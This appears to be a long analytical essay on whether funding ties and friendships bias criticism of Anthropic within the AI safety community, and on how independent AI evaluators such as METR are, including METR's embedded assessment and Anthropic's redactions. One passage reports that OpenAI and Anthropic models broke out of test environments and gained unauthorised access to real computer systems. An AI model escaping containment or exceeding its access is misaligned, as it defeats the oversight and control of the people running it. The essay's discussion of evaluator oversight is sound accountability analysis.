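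In computer science, the evidence that ties are common is stronger than the evidence that they have any effect. Abdalla and Abdalla examined the public records of 267 professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley.

| Professors with a tie to a large technology company | Among those with clear records | As a share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grant or award | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% |
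| Any tie, including student funding and past jobs | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| Any tie, professors who had published on AI ethics | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

People usually quote the higher percentages, which leave out everyone whose record was unclear. The broad definition also counts a single internship as a tie. Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether professors with ties reached different conclusions, and they stress that they are not questioning anyone's integrity.

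Hagendorff and Meding found that papers from industry considered social impact no less than academic papers did. This counts against the simplest theory, that company money makes researchers ignore harm. But they measured this by searching for particular words, and a paper can mention a harm without criticising the company that caused it.

Some people who are wary of regulation also have hidden ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined an article whose seventeen authors wanted strong evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. The article did not disclose the company affiliations of five authors, including Meta's vice president for AI research and several founders of AI businesses. Critics of effective altruism who think such ties discredit an argument should apply the same rule to this article.

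### How far does this apply to foundations?

The medical figures do not apply directly to a foundation that owns Anthropic shares. A drug company that sponsors a trial sells the product being tested, may run the study itself and can gain a great deal from one good result. The foundation sells nothing, and one grantee's report would hardly affect the value of its shares. It may also have a strong interest in hearing criticism, because donors who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should be eager to learn about dangerous models. The closest match to a sponsored drug trial would be an evaluation by an organization that took money from a lab, for example through Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund.

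The medical research is still relevant because it shows that a whole field can favour its sponsors without fraud, and in ways that the usual quality checks do not explain. AI safety research also leaves more to personal judgement than a drug trial does. It is reasonable to expect that foundations with shares in a lab have some effect, probably smaller than that of drug companies' money, but there is no good estimate of its size.

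### Can readers judge the arguments on their merits?

Some effective altruists prefer, with good reason, to judge a person's arguments without considering their funding or friendships. An argument is no less valid because its author owns shares. People with ties to the labs often know the most about them, and readers who dismissed them all would have to rely on people who know less. Accusing someone of having a motive is also an easy way to avoid answering their point.

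Readers can judge a mathematical proof or an interpretation of a public document on its merits because they can check everything themselves. This works less well for a report on confidential tests, where they can't see which questions the author decided not to ask. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta. When its researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted results that luck alone would produce up to one time in ten. Collaborative studies of Facebook's possible harm to the 2020 US election used a stricter test. One of them found that people who stopped using the platform voted for Donald Trump slightly less often. That result was reported as not significant, but it would have passed the looser test. Stricter tests are good practice in a study that asks many questions at once, so a reader of either paper alone would have seen nothing wrong.

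Authors may not notice their own bias. Hagendorff and Meding describe research in which people judged fairness, and their own resistance to influence, in ways that served their own interests. Abdalla and Abdalla met academics who thought peer review was enough protection, and replied that medicine and public health also have peer review, but nobody in those fields considers it a solution to the problems of industry funding.

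Alleging unnoticed bias is risky, however, because a denial cannot disprove it. Anyone who makes the charge should say in advance what evidence would lead them to withdraw it. Such bias could also affect Anthropic's opponents, some of whom have built an audience or a political campaign on attacking the company.

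## Does the AI safety community hold back in fact?

Some people in the AI safety community say they have withheld criticism, though they cite fear of funders more often than fear of Anthropic. Others have publicly attacked Anthropic, and in 2026 several prominent figures broke with the company. Many people could still be withholding criticism even though others speak openly.

### People who say they held back

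A few months after FTX collapsed, a researcher who had also worked as a grantmaker wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about what people in the movement find hard to say. The movement had only a few funders, and they seemed to share most of their opinions, so upsetting one could feel like being banned for life from nearly all the movement's senior jobs. The researcher knew and respected many of these funders but was still nervous around them. The researcher also thought that the people with the best criticisms mostly kept quiet, and that the loudest critics had less to lose and often understood less.

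Two philosophers who had criticised the movement replied. One said he found it deeply uncomfortable. He knew many people who doubted longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a leading moral priority, but had concluded it wasn't smart to say so. The other writes a blog criticising effective altruism, and the movement regularly invites him to its events because of it. He said he had found effective altruists more open to criticism than many other communities he belonged to, though he couldn't say he had never been frightened.

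One account concerns Anthropic itself rather than funders or doctrines. A member of the safety community asked several Anthropic employees at a party about Moskovitz's belief that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI. Their general reaction was that this was a little strange and that they didn't know what had happened, and the conversation moved on. The questioner later called the matter an extremely big deal and regretted letting it pass. The questioner described an awkward moment that everyone allowed to end, and did not mention any threat or worry about money.

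An anonymous writer posted *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* and then deleted most of it. One reader thought the post unnecessary because Anthropic's staff had probably considered the matter already. Another wanted a more detailed version, saying that newcomers to AI safety tended to like Anthropic by default because of its links with effective altruism. The writer said only that they didn't like the post either, though they may have deleted the text out of fear.

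Employers may also see their employees' public writing before it is published. Communications staff at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic saw Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) before he published it, and readers can't tell whether he softened an earlier draft.

Some members, including a global health worker in Uganda, also complain that the forum discourages any talk of conflicts of interest. He remembered three such disputes about AI. The most important to him was Karnofsky's defence of changes to Anthropic's safety framework, which he found less convincing than Karnofsky's usual arguments. He wanted people to keep considering the arguments but give somewhat less weight to opinions from those with money or power at stake. Another reader doubted that the subject was taboo, because members constantly discuss how safety researchers end up making AI more powerful.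 That reader asked for examples of anyone being told to drop the subject.

The testimony makes it likely that some self-censorship happens. But the testimony comes from a handful of people, most of whom wrote about discomfort in general, and it offers no way to estimate how common self-censorship is or to tell whether Anthropic benefits from it more than other companies do.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

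Holly Elmore of PauseAI US claims that Coefficient Giving refuses to fund her group to protect Anthropic. The best-documented case of the funder turning away from part of its own community is instead Good Ventures' 2024 decision to stop funding several small areas, which together made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants. Open Philanthropy announced the decision in *An update from Good Ventures*.

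The announcement didn't fully list the areas, so readers pieced together a list that included wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds (research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). The research group Rethink Priorities lost support for its work on invertebrates and wild animals, according to a reply in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, promised to sustain its insect work through 2026.

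Oliver Habryka was the decision's most persistent critic. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Open Philanthropy had supported LessWrong, but Habryka understood that it could no longer fund Lightcone at all, although Lightcone works on AI safety. He argued that Good Ventures had blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions rather than simply narrowing its priorities, and that this is dangerous in a field where nobody yet knows which conclusions are right.

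Moskovitz answered him in the same discussion. (He later deleted his account, so his comments now appear without his name.) He said he couldn't know every grantee but felt responsible for what they did, and had disagreed with the results too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. He said he needed to cut with "broad strokes" because more selective cuts hadn't worked. He accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", relying on Habryka's account of how people at Open Philanthropy felt. He said he hadn't intended the effect and would try to reduce it.

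The two men disagreed about the motive. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claims that in 2023 or early 2024 Moskovitz began to worry more about his reputation. He says projects then had to be obviously safe for the funder's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warn that the episode is one-sided, since Open Philanthropy sent a written response instead of a guest.

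Moskovitz rejected the idea that he cared only about public relations. He said energy, attention, stress and political influence were scarcer resources than his money, and he feared retribution for the couple's work in national politics. He also didn't want to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. A podcast listener, who admitted to knowing little of the background, thought the real disagreement was moral. In the listener's view, Moskovitz objected on principle to supporting events that welcomed people with racist views, and Habryka had mistaken this for a fear of bad publicity.

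Whichever account is right, criticism of AI companies wasn't on the readers' list. The withdrawal shows that one donor's preferences can close down a line of research, which is the "selection" effect people worry about with industry funding. It doesn't show that Moskovitz wanted to protect Anthropic, and he has since publicly told the company to slow down. Lightcone's case is the most relevant because it maintains the forum where some of the sharpest attacks on Anthropic appear, but nothing Moskovitz wrote suggests that he objected to them.

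His reasons may also explain the refusal that Elmore complains about. A donor who wants to choose fewer battles would probably avoid funding a group that campaigns to halt AI development, whichever company it opposed. The charge of serving Anthropic would then be false, even though the group would still get no money. The charge would be more credible if Coefficient Giving readily funded campaigns against OpenAI by name but rejected similar campaigns against Anthropic. Funders rarely publish the applications they reject or their reasons, so neither Elmore nor her critics can easily check whether this happens.

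In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider grants for work on digital minds, and would look at a wider range of proposals on right-of-centre AI policy. This partial reversal is evidence against a permanent blacklist, although projects that closed in the meantime would gain little from it.

The discussion is a good example of people openly criticising a funder. Habryka told Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, that his giving was on the whole quite bad for the world, and several grantees and former grantees joined in. But one commenter questioned Open Philanthropy's account anonymously and wouldn't reveal any sources. Moskovitz decided to explain less in future because he felt that people used every extra detail to attack him. Future grantees will therefore have to guess more about what he dislikes, which tends to make people cautious.

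### Two long cases against Anthropic

In 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, published a long case for treating Anthropic as untrustworthy. He starts with Moskovitz, who came away from his conversations with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI. Samin reports that Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, which was also an early investor in Anthropic, understood the same. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did push the frontier, without acknowledging any change of policy.

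Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it should act as though AI might be very hard to make safe until it had good evidence otherwise, and that it would sound the alarm if the evidence was discouraging. Samin also asks what evidence would make it do so, and finds no public answer. He accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety framework and of lobbying against the kind of rules it claimed to favour. He advises employees to treat Anthropic as an ordinary company in a race and to demand answers from its leaders.

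Some Anthropic employees had already replied that staying behind the frontier might have been a practical priority a couple of years earlier, but was never an explicit commitment. They may be right, since two listeners can mistake a statement of intent for a promise. But if Amodei knew that investors had taken it as a promise, he had a duty to correct them before accepting their money, especially because they were investing for the sake of safety.

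Other readers on LessWrong criticised Samin's method. One agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" but thought Samin was trying to lower trust in the company more than to understand it, and would have preferred a few well-supported charges. The same reader acknowledged that this standard makes criticism harder. Another found it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were conspiring to deceive their staff, and thought it more likely that the leaders meant well but had biased, self-serving beliefs about what was good for the mission.

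Readers can check what Samin says about published documents, such as the disappearance of a commitment from the safety framework, but several of his other claims rest on private conversations or unnamed sources. His case is still strong evidence that some people in this community will accuse Anthropic's leaders of dishonesty. Even a contributor who thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier said its leaders had been either dishonest about their intentions or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour.

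Remmelt Ellen, another writer in the community, argued the same year that the people who founded Anthropic had already done great harm at OpenAI by speeding up AI. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, early versions of the technology behind ChatGPT. In January 2020, a majority of Anthropic's future founders published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves as developers increase its size, data and computing power. Ellen thinks the paper showed competitors how to catch up, and that GPT-3 got the attention of researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies.

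The usual defence is that somebody else would have built such models soon anyway. Ellen replies that Google had the necessary technology but declined to invest heavily in it until ChatGPT appeared. Much of this comes from the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, though he calls his own essay unbalanced. He also notes that Ilya Sutskever, who was not part of Amodei's circle, officially directed OpenAI's work on larger models, so it is hard to say how much would have changed if Amodei had refused.

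Anthropic's published reasoning partly answers Ellen. The company argued in 2023 that many safety methods work only on large models and that some of the worst dangers may appear only in very capable ones, so a safety lab has to build such models. It acknowledged that this research could speed up the release of dangerous technology and promised to try to avoid that. Ellen's complaint is that Anthropic's founders had already sped up its release by then and continued to do so.

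### The break of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of several AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. Signing took less courage than accusing an employer, since a thousand colleagues had signed too and the request went to the government. By September the chief executives of several labs, including Amodei, were also calling for a slower pace.

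Jacob Coxon went much further when he resigned from Anthropic that month. The 27-year-old researcher worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

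*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Coxon's argument that the labs' safety work is inadequate to the pressure they are under, though he didn't claim it was fake. He thinks the labs' researchers see the dangers clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thinks private companies shouldn't make this decision for everyone on their own.

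Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. This is hard to reconcile with a company that silences its staff. However, Hubinger defended his employer's intentions, and the danger he described would apply to any lab.

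Anthropic didn't immediately respond to the resignation. Later that month, the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he really believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei instead insisted that Anthropic wasn't Coxon's main concern, and Coxon denied this almost at once. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, recounts the exchange in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026, posted as So8res).

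Soares published it on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because you expect to do it more safely than your rivals. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice. He thinks Anthropic's leaders have failed in that duty and calls the company's public communications "slimy".

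On the same day, Nolan reports, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. Coxon spoke to the crowd. In 2025 a student had complained on the effective altruism forum that more than 700 people attended one of the movement's conferences, while AI protests in the city drew fewer than 50. The November protest was larger, but still much smaller than Anthropic's workforce of more than 5,000.

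Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, and remained true to that vision.

Other critics give Anthropic more credit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has written about AI risk for years, thinks a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he praises it for taking bold stands despite real harm to itself, but calls its safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), by the pseudonymous CA23, calls the company's plan deeply flawed. As CA23 understands it, Anthropic means to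 race to build the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to pause for safety research. CA23 doubts that the lead will last even a month. But the essay begins with six arguments in Anthropic's favour, including that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Critics inside the community have made specific, harsh charges on its own forums. Soares and Samin accuse Anthropic's leaders of misleading people, and Ellen accuses its founders of causing much of the danger they warn about. Friendship and money have therefore not made such criticism unthinkable.

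### Did the critics have anything to lose?

Many of the harshest critics had little to lose from Anthropic by the time they spoke. Coxon gave up his shares to leave after only four months at the company, two months before his first equity would have vested, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said, which suggests that he thinks his former colleagues do. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he could conceivably gain if Anthropic alone suffered, but he condemned both companies. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what competitive pressure would do later.

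Habryka had already lost most of his support from Open Philanthropy when he challenged Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy had also funded Soares's institute in the past, but that evidently didn't stop him from speaking out about a company in which the funder's main donor had invested. This counts in the funders' favour, though a past grant is a weaker test than one that is about to come up for renewal.

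Hubinger and the other Anthropic employee who publicly agreed with Coxon had more at stake. Their statements, made two months before the company listed its shares, show that current staff can speak bluntly about the danger from AI. But they were agreeing with a warning about both companies. An employee publicly accusing Anthropic's managers of breaking a specific promise would be a stronger test.

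If Adler is right that many researchers think Anthropic is the company most likely to kill everyone, few of them have said so publicly under their own names. They may have told colleagues and seen no need to tell the press, they may be afraid for their careers, or Adler may know an unusual group of people. Adler's second-hand report isn't enough to show which explanation is right, but self-censorship would produce a large gap between what researchers say in private and in public.

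People may also criticise labs mildly for innocent reasons. One reader who answered the student thought that many effective altruists prefer quiet research and policy work to protest. Another had become more optimistic about AI safety through technical work, and believed that researchers could learn how to make advanced models safe only by studying them. Someone with that view has less reason to criticise Anthropic. The student, however, suspected that many safety advocates hoped to work at Anthropic or another lab and wouldn't publicly denounce a future employer.

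### Was OpenAI criticised sooner or more harshly?

Nobody appears to have measured whether the community treats OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic for similar acts. The easiest comparison is between the two companies' secret exit agreements. OpenAI's were more coercive and came to light about six weeks before Habryka revealed that Anthropic had used similar ones.

The delay is weak evidence of reluctance to criticize Anthropic. A journalist with leaked documents broke the story about OpenAI, whereas Anthropic's former employees were under contract not to mention their agreements. When the news came out, members of the community pressed Anthropic for answers. Habryka was about as harsh as OpenAI's critics had been, accusing an Anthropic co-founder of a "straightforward lie" about how clear the contracts had been.

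Other evidence suggests that Anthropic did enjoy some early goodwill. When the former grantmaker wrote about uncomfortable criticism, they gave OpenAI and DeepMind as examples of labs that people argued about calling out. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a commitment from its safety framework without announcing it, and Samin could find only one outsider who had pointed this out publicly, in a forum comment. A similar change at OpenAI might have drawn more attention, or people might have missed that too.

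The reluctance didn't begin with Anthropic either, and it looks like part of a general leniency towards frontier labs. Another forum member had noticed that well-informed people were changing their minds about OpenAI and DeepMind without explaining why, and assumed that publicly criticising such important organisations was risky. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* complains that the careers adviser 80,000 Hours listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic on its job board without warning applicants about either company's past behaviour.

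Critics may also treat the two labs differently because the labs behave differently. CA23, who does not admire Anthropic's strategy, thinks its models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday use. Samin thinks rival companies acted much worse over a proposed California safety law, though he attributes Anthropic's better record to pressure from its own staff. If they are right, an impartial observer would criticise OpenAI more often, so simply counting hostile articles about each company would make fair critics look biased.

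### What a fair test would look like

A better test would compare how different groups responded to the same events. Two announcements from the summer of 2026 look promising for this. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their tests in response.

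Researchers could begin by listing every organisation that regularly comments on AI safety. They would record which ones have ties to Anthropic, such as a funder that owns Anthropic shares, before reading anything the organisations wrote. They would then collect what each organisation published in the month after each announcement. Assistants would remove author and company names, and other people would judge whether each text criticised the lab and how severely. An organisation that published nothing would stay in the data and count as silent.

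Suppose the results looked like this.

| | Criticised OpenAI | Criticised Anthropic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 groups with ties to Anthropic | 18 (60%) | 9 (30%) | 30 points |
| 30 groups without such ties | 18 (60%) | 15 (50%) | 10 points |

The groups without ties were easier on Anthropic by 10 percentage points, perhaps because its incident was less serious, while the groups with ties were easier on it by 30 points. The severity of the incident can't explain the extra 20 points. With only 60 groups, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, so the researchers would have to repeat the exercise for many pairs of events. They should choose the events and publish their method in advance, because anyone who picks the cases afterwards can select ones that make either side look guilty.

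Even a reliable gap wouldn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because groups that already approve of Anthropic may be more likely to win grants from its admirers. Following the same groups over time would help. If an organisation became milder about Anthropic after the company's employees began funding it, and blunter after the funding ended, influence would be a better explanation than selection. Groups that lost funding for reasons unrelated to their opinions of Anthropic, as some did in 2024, would be especially informative.

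This method still misses criticism that people decided not to write. If 40 people publish complaints about Anthropic in a year, readers can't tell whether 45 people had something to say or 400 did. The people who publish are also unlikely to be typical, since those with the most to lose are the most likely to stay silent. More published criticism would show that more people feel able to speak, but not that everyone does.

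An anonymous survey could reach some of the people who stay silent, though many might not trust a promise of anonymity in such a small field. Social scientists address this problem with a list experiment. A random half of the respondents receive four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half also receive a fifth, such as "I have withheld criticism of Anthropic because it might cost me a grant or a job." If the average is 1.9 in the first half and 2.1 in the second, about 20 per cent of the second half have held back, and nobody can tell which ones. Another group could receive the same statement about OpenAI, to show whether Anthropic is a special case. The survey would need many respondents to measure such small differences, and it would miss people who have softened their views without noticing.

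## Are the evaluators of AI models independent of the developers?

METR, the best-known evaluator of AI models, takes no money from the companies it assesses, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. In 2026 Anthropic used its control over that access to prevent the publication of most of the evidence for one of METR's main findings. The claim that METR's funding depends on Anthropic's share price has much weaker support.

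### What METR does and who pays for it

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It aims to find out whether the companies building the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. METR says it has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

METR also developed an early version of the idea that a lab's safeguards should depend on what tests show its models can do. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea, including Anthropic with its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR therefore reviews companies that follow a type of policy it helped invent, and its own reputation depends partly on whether such policies work.

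Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED, the conference organiser. METR's published list of supporters also includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, two organisations that advise donors, have contributed from pooled funds, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to METR.

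METR refuses money from AI companies, and it cannot take donations "made by or at the direction of" people who work at frontier labs. The phrase "at the direction of" matters because many Anthropic employees give through donor-advised funds, where they only recommend recipients. METR is therefore turning down what may become the largest source of money for AI safety. However, the rule does not mention former employees, who may still own shares, and it arguably does not cover an employee's gift to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR.

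METR does accept free tokens, the fragments of text that labs count to charge customers for what a model reads and writes. It uses them for everyday research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a lab that cut off the supply would slow METR down or raise its costs. Paying for tokens would remove the gift, but METR's donors' money would then go to the labs, and METR would still need the labs' permission to test unreleased models.

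Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR should record the potential conflicts and contributions of everyone involved in each assessment. It should then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this record would trust the assessment materially less, according to the passage that Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. This test resembles the OECD's definition of a perceived conflict, but a difficulty is that METR's own staff have to imagine what the outsider would think. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest.

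Ajeya Cotra, now on METR's technical staff, is the best-known person to have moved there from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). She spent years at Open Philanthropy, where she wrote an influential forecast of when transformative AI might arrive and later led grants for technical safety research. Her move adds to the personal ties between METR and Anthropic, though it gives METR no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy for much of her time there, now helps design the policy under which Anthropic reports its risks.

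### Does METR depend on Anthropic's share price?

Bass's charge that METR is on Anthropic's payroll depends on Good Ventures owning the Anthropic shares and on its money reaching METR through other organisations. The first is unconfirmed, because Moskovitz and Tuna have not said who received their shares.

There is little sign of direct grants either. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's published list of supporters. The list ends with thanks to "many others", so their absence doesn't prove they gave nothing, but leaving out the largest funder in the field would be a serious omission for an organisation that presents its funding as a guarantee of its accuracy. However, in 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for Christiano's Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team before becoming a separate organisation.

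Coefficient Giving may have funded METR indirectly. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR all along, but admits to having no proof. The claim is plausible, but no other published account seems to confirm the grant. METR or RAND could easily confirm or deny it.

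If Gyges is right about the grant and Bass is right about the shares, the grant is a lot of money for a small nonprofit. METR has about 35 employees. If each one costs $400,000 a year, including computers and office space, METR spends $14 million a year and the grant would pay for eight or nine months of work.

Even so, the effect of the share price would be modest. If Anthropic shares made up half of the foundation's assets and their price halved, the foundation would lose a quarter of its wealth. If it then cut every grant by a quarter, and RAND passed the whole cut on to METR, a later grant of the same kind would be worth $7.5 million instead of $10 million. METR would lose about two months' spending. This would be noticeable but would not force METR to close, and it could ask other donors for money.

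Bass's account also leaves out two of METR's named supporters, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, is the main source of the money that the Fund helps to distribute. Eric Schmidt, who also invested in that round, founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife. These supporters therefore link METR to two of Anthropic's first backers, independently of RAND. Measuring METR's exposure to Anthropic would start with how many Anthropic shares the two men still own and how much they have contributed to METR, but neither figure is public.

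Anthropic does not pay METR, but some of METR's money comes from people who invested in Anthropic. A fall in Anthropic's share price would probably hurt METR only slightly. METR could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing how much each large donor gave and asking those donors whether they own shares in a frontier lab.

### The case against METR as a watchdog

Gyges wrote the essay in September 2026, after Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "such as METR" the same access as employees and compared them to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges finds the comparison absurd and argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to throw out.

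Gyges argues that METR is close to the AI labs, citing METR's own disclosures that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also houses some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. METR also thanked Karnofsky, who is now at Anthropic, in its early work.

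METR's website lists 25 technical staff, and six of its people now have desks at Anthropic. Gyges's joke that METR might not have enough relevant staff for a poker game is therefore an exaggeration, but six people cannot follow everything that Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees do.

The point about authority is the strongest. A bank supervisor works for the state, and a bank that shut one out would be breaking the law. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and METR's staff know that. Independent funding would not change this, and neither would hiring evaluators with no personal ties to Anthropic.

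The essay goes too far when it calls Amodei's comparison a malicious lie and says METR became complicit by not correcting it. METR had tried to correct a similar impression in 2024, when it said that it had never meant to claim that it audited companies or provided meaningful oversight of them, and that it wanted to avoid making them look safer than they were. On the question of size, METR argued in the same period that the labs' unwillingness to share information limited evaluation more than its own capacity did.

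METR appears not to have answered Gyges directly. Nine days later Cotra published *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), in which she says she speaks only for herself. She does not present it as a reply, but it bears on the same promise. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make safety claims precise enough to verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore argues that evaluators should publish the evidence and let others argue over it, so that everyone doesn't have to rely on opaque judgements.

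Publishing the evidence is a good answer to part of the complaint about friendships between evaluators and developers. Those friendships matter much less if outsiders can look at the same figures and disagree. When evaluators can't publish the evidence, readers have to trust them, and the friendships make that harder.

At the end of November, Bak-Coleman, a social scientist who has also studied industry influence on technology research, made a broader case about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, among them METR, which had published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. He traces how people and money move between labs, effective altruist charities and the forum's members. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI, then a research centre with effective altruist funding, then Longview Philanthropy, which also supports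 METR. A METR board member was a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce.

He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that charities funded by their investors had set up the inspectors. Few people would call those inspectors independent. He expects the objection that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charities and that many former lab employees have sold theirs. He replies that he is describing a structure, not anyone's intentions, and that the public must be able to see that evaluators are independent.

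His map shows ties but not whether they changed any finding. He also says that he relied heavily on AI to draw it and asks readers to report mistakes. The oil comparison is imperfect because many of these donors began giving out of fear of the technology, while oil investors seldom invest out of fear of oil. But he is right that outsiders can't see good intentions. They can't tell a donor who wants bad news about a model from one who would prefer not to hear it, and under METR's own conflict policy, the outsider's view is the one that counts.

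### METR's desks at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team such access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant because some of it could help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see the unpublished information and tell the public their conclusions.

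Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence. It defines independence as owning no equity in the company they assess and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR, as an organisation, clearly meets the equity condition. Whether it meets the other is less clear, because it uses free tokens from Anthropic and works on the company's equipment in its offices. An evaluator can't work inside a company without some support of this kind. The test is how badly METR would suffer if Anthropic withdrew all of it, and METR has enough other work to survive that.

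The fullest description of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic is in a Chinese report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware and workspace, and they can use its internal tools and systems roughly as its own risk-assessment team can. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risk. It does not pay METR. Altman had praised Amodei's idea in September, but OpenAI had announced no comparable plan a month later.

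Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) treats this as the main news. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive material (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

As a safeguard against Anthropic misusing its power to remove material, METR may say whether anything was removed and whether its findings depended on it. Earlier terms were looser on this point. For a risk report covering several developers in February and March 2026, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information it could disclose, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

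### The assessment of 5 November

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its first big report from inside Anthropic, which examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data.

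METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

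Anthropic's reason is serious. If the company has found a faster way to improve models, publishing it could help rivals move faster, which is the danger METR exists to warn about. Secrecy also protects a commercial advantage. Both motives would lead Anthropic to delete much the same pages, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

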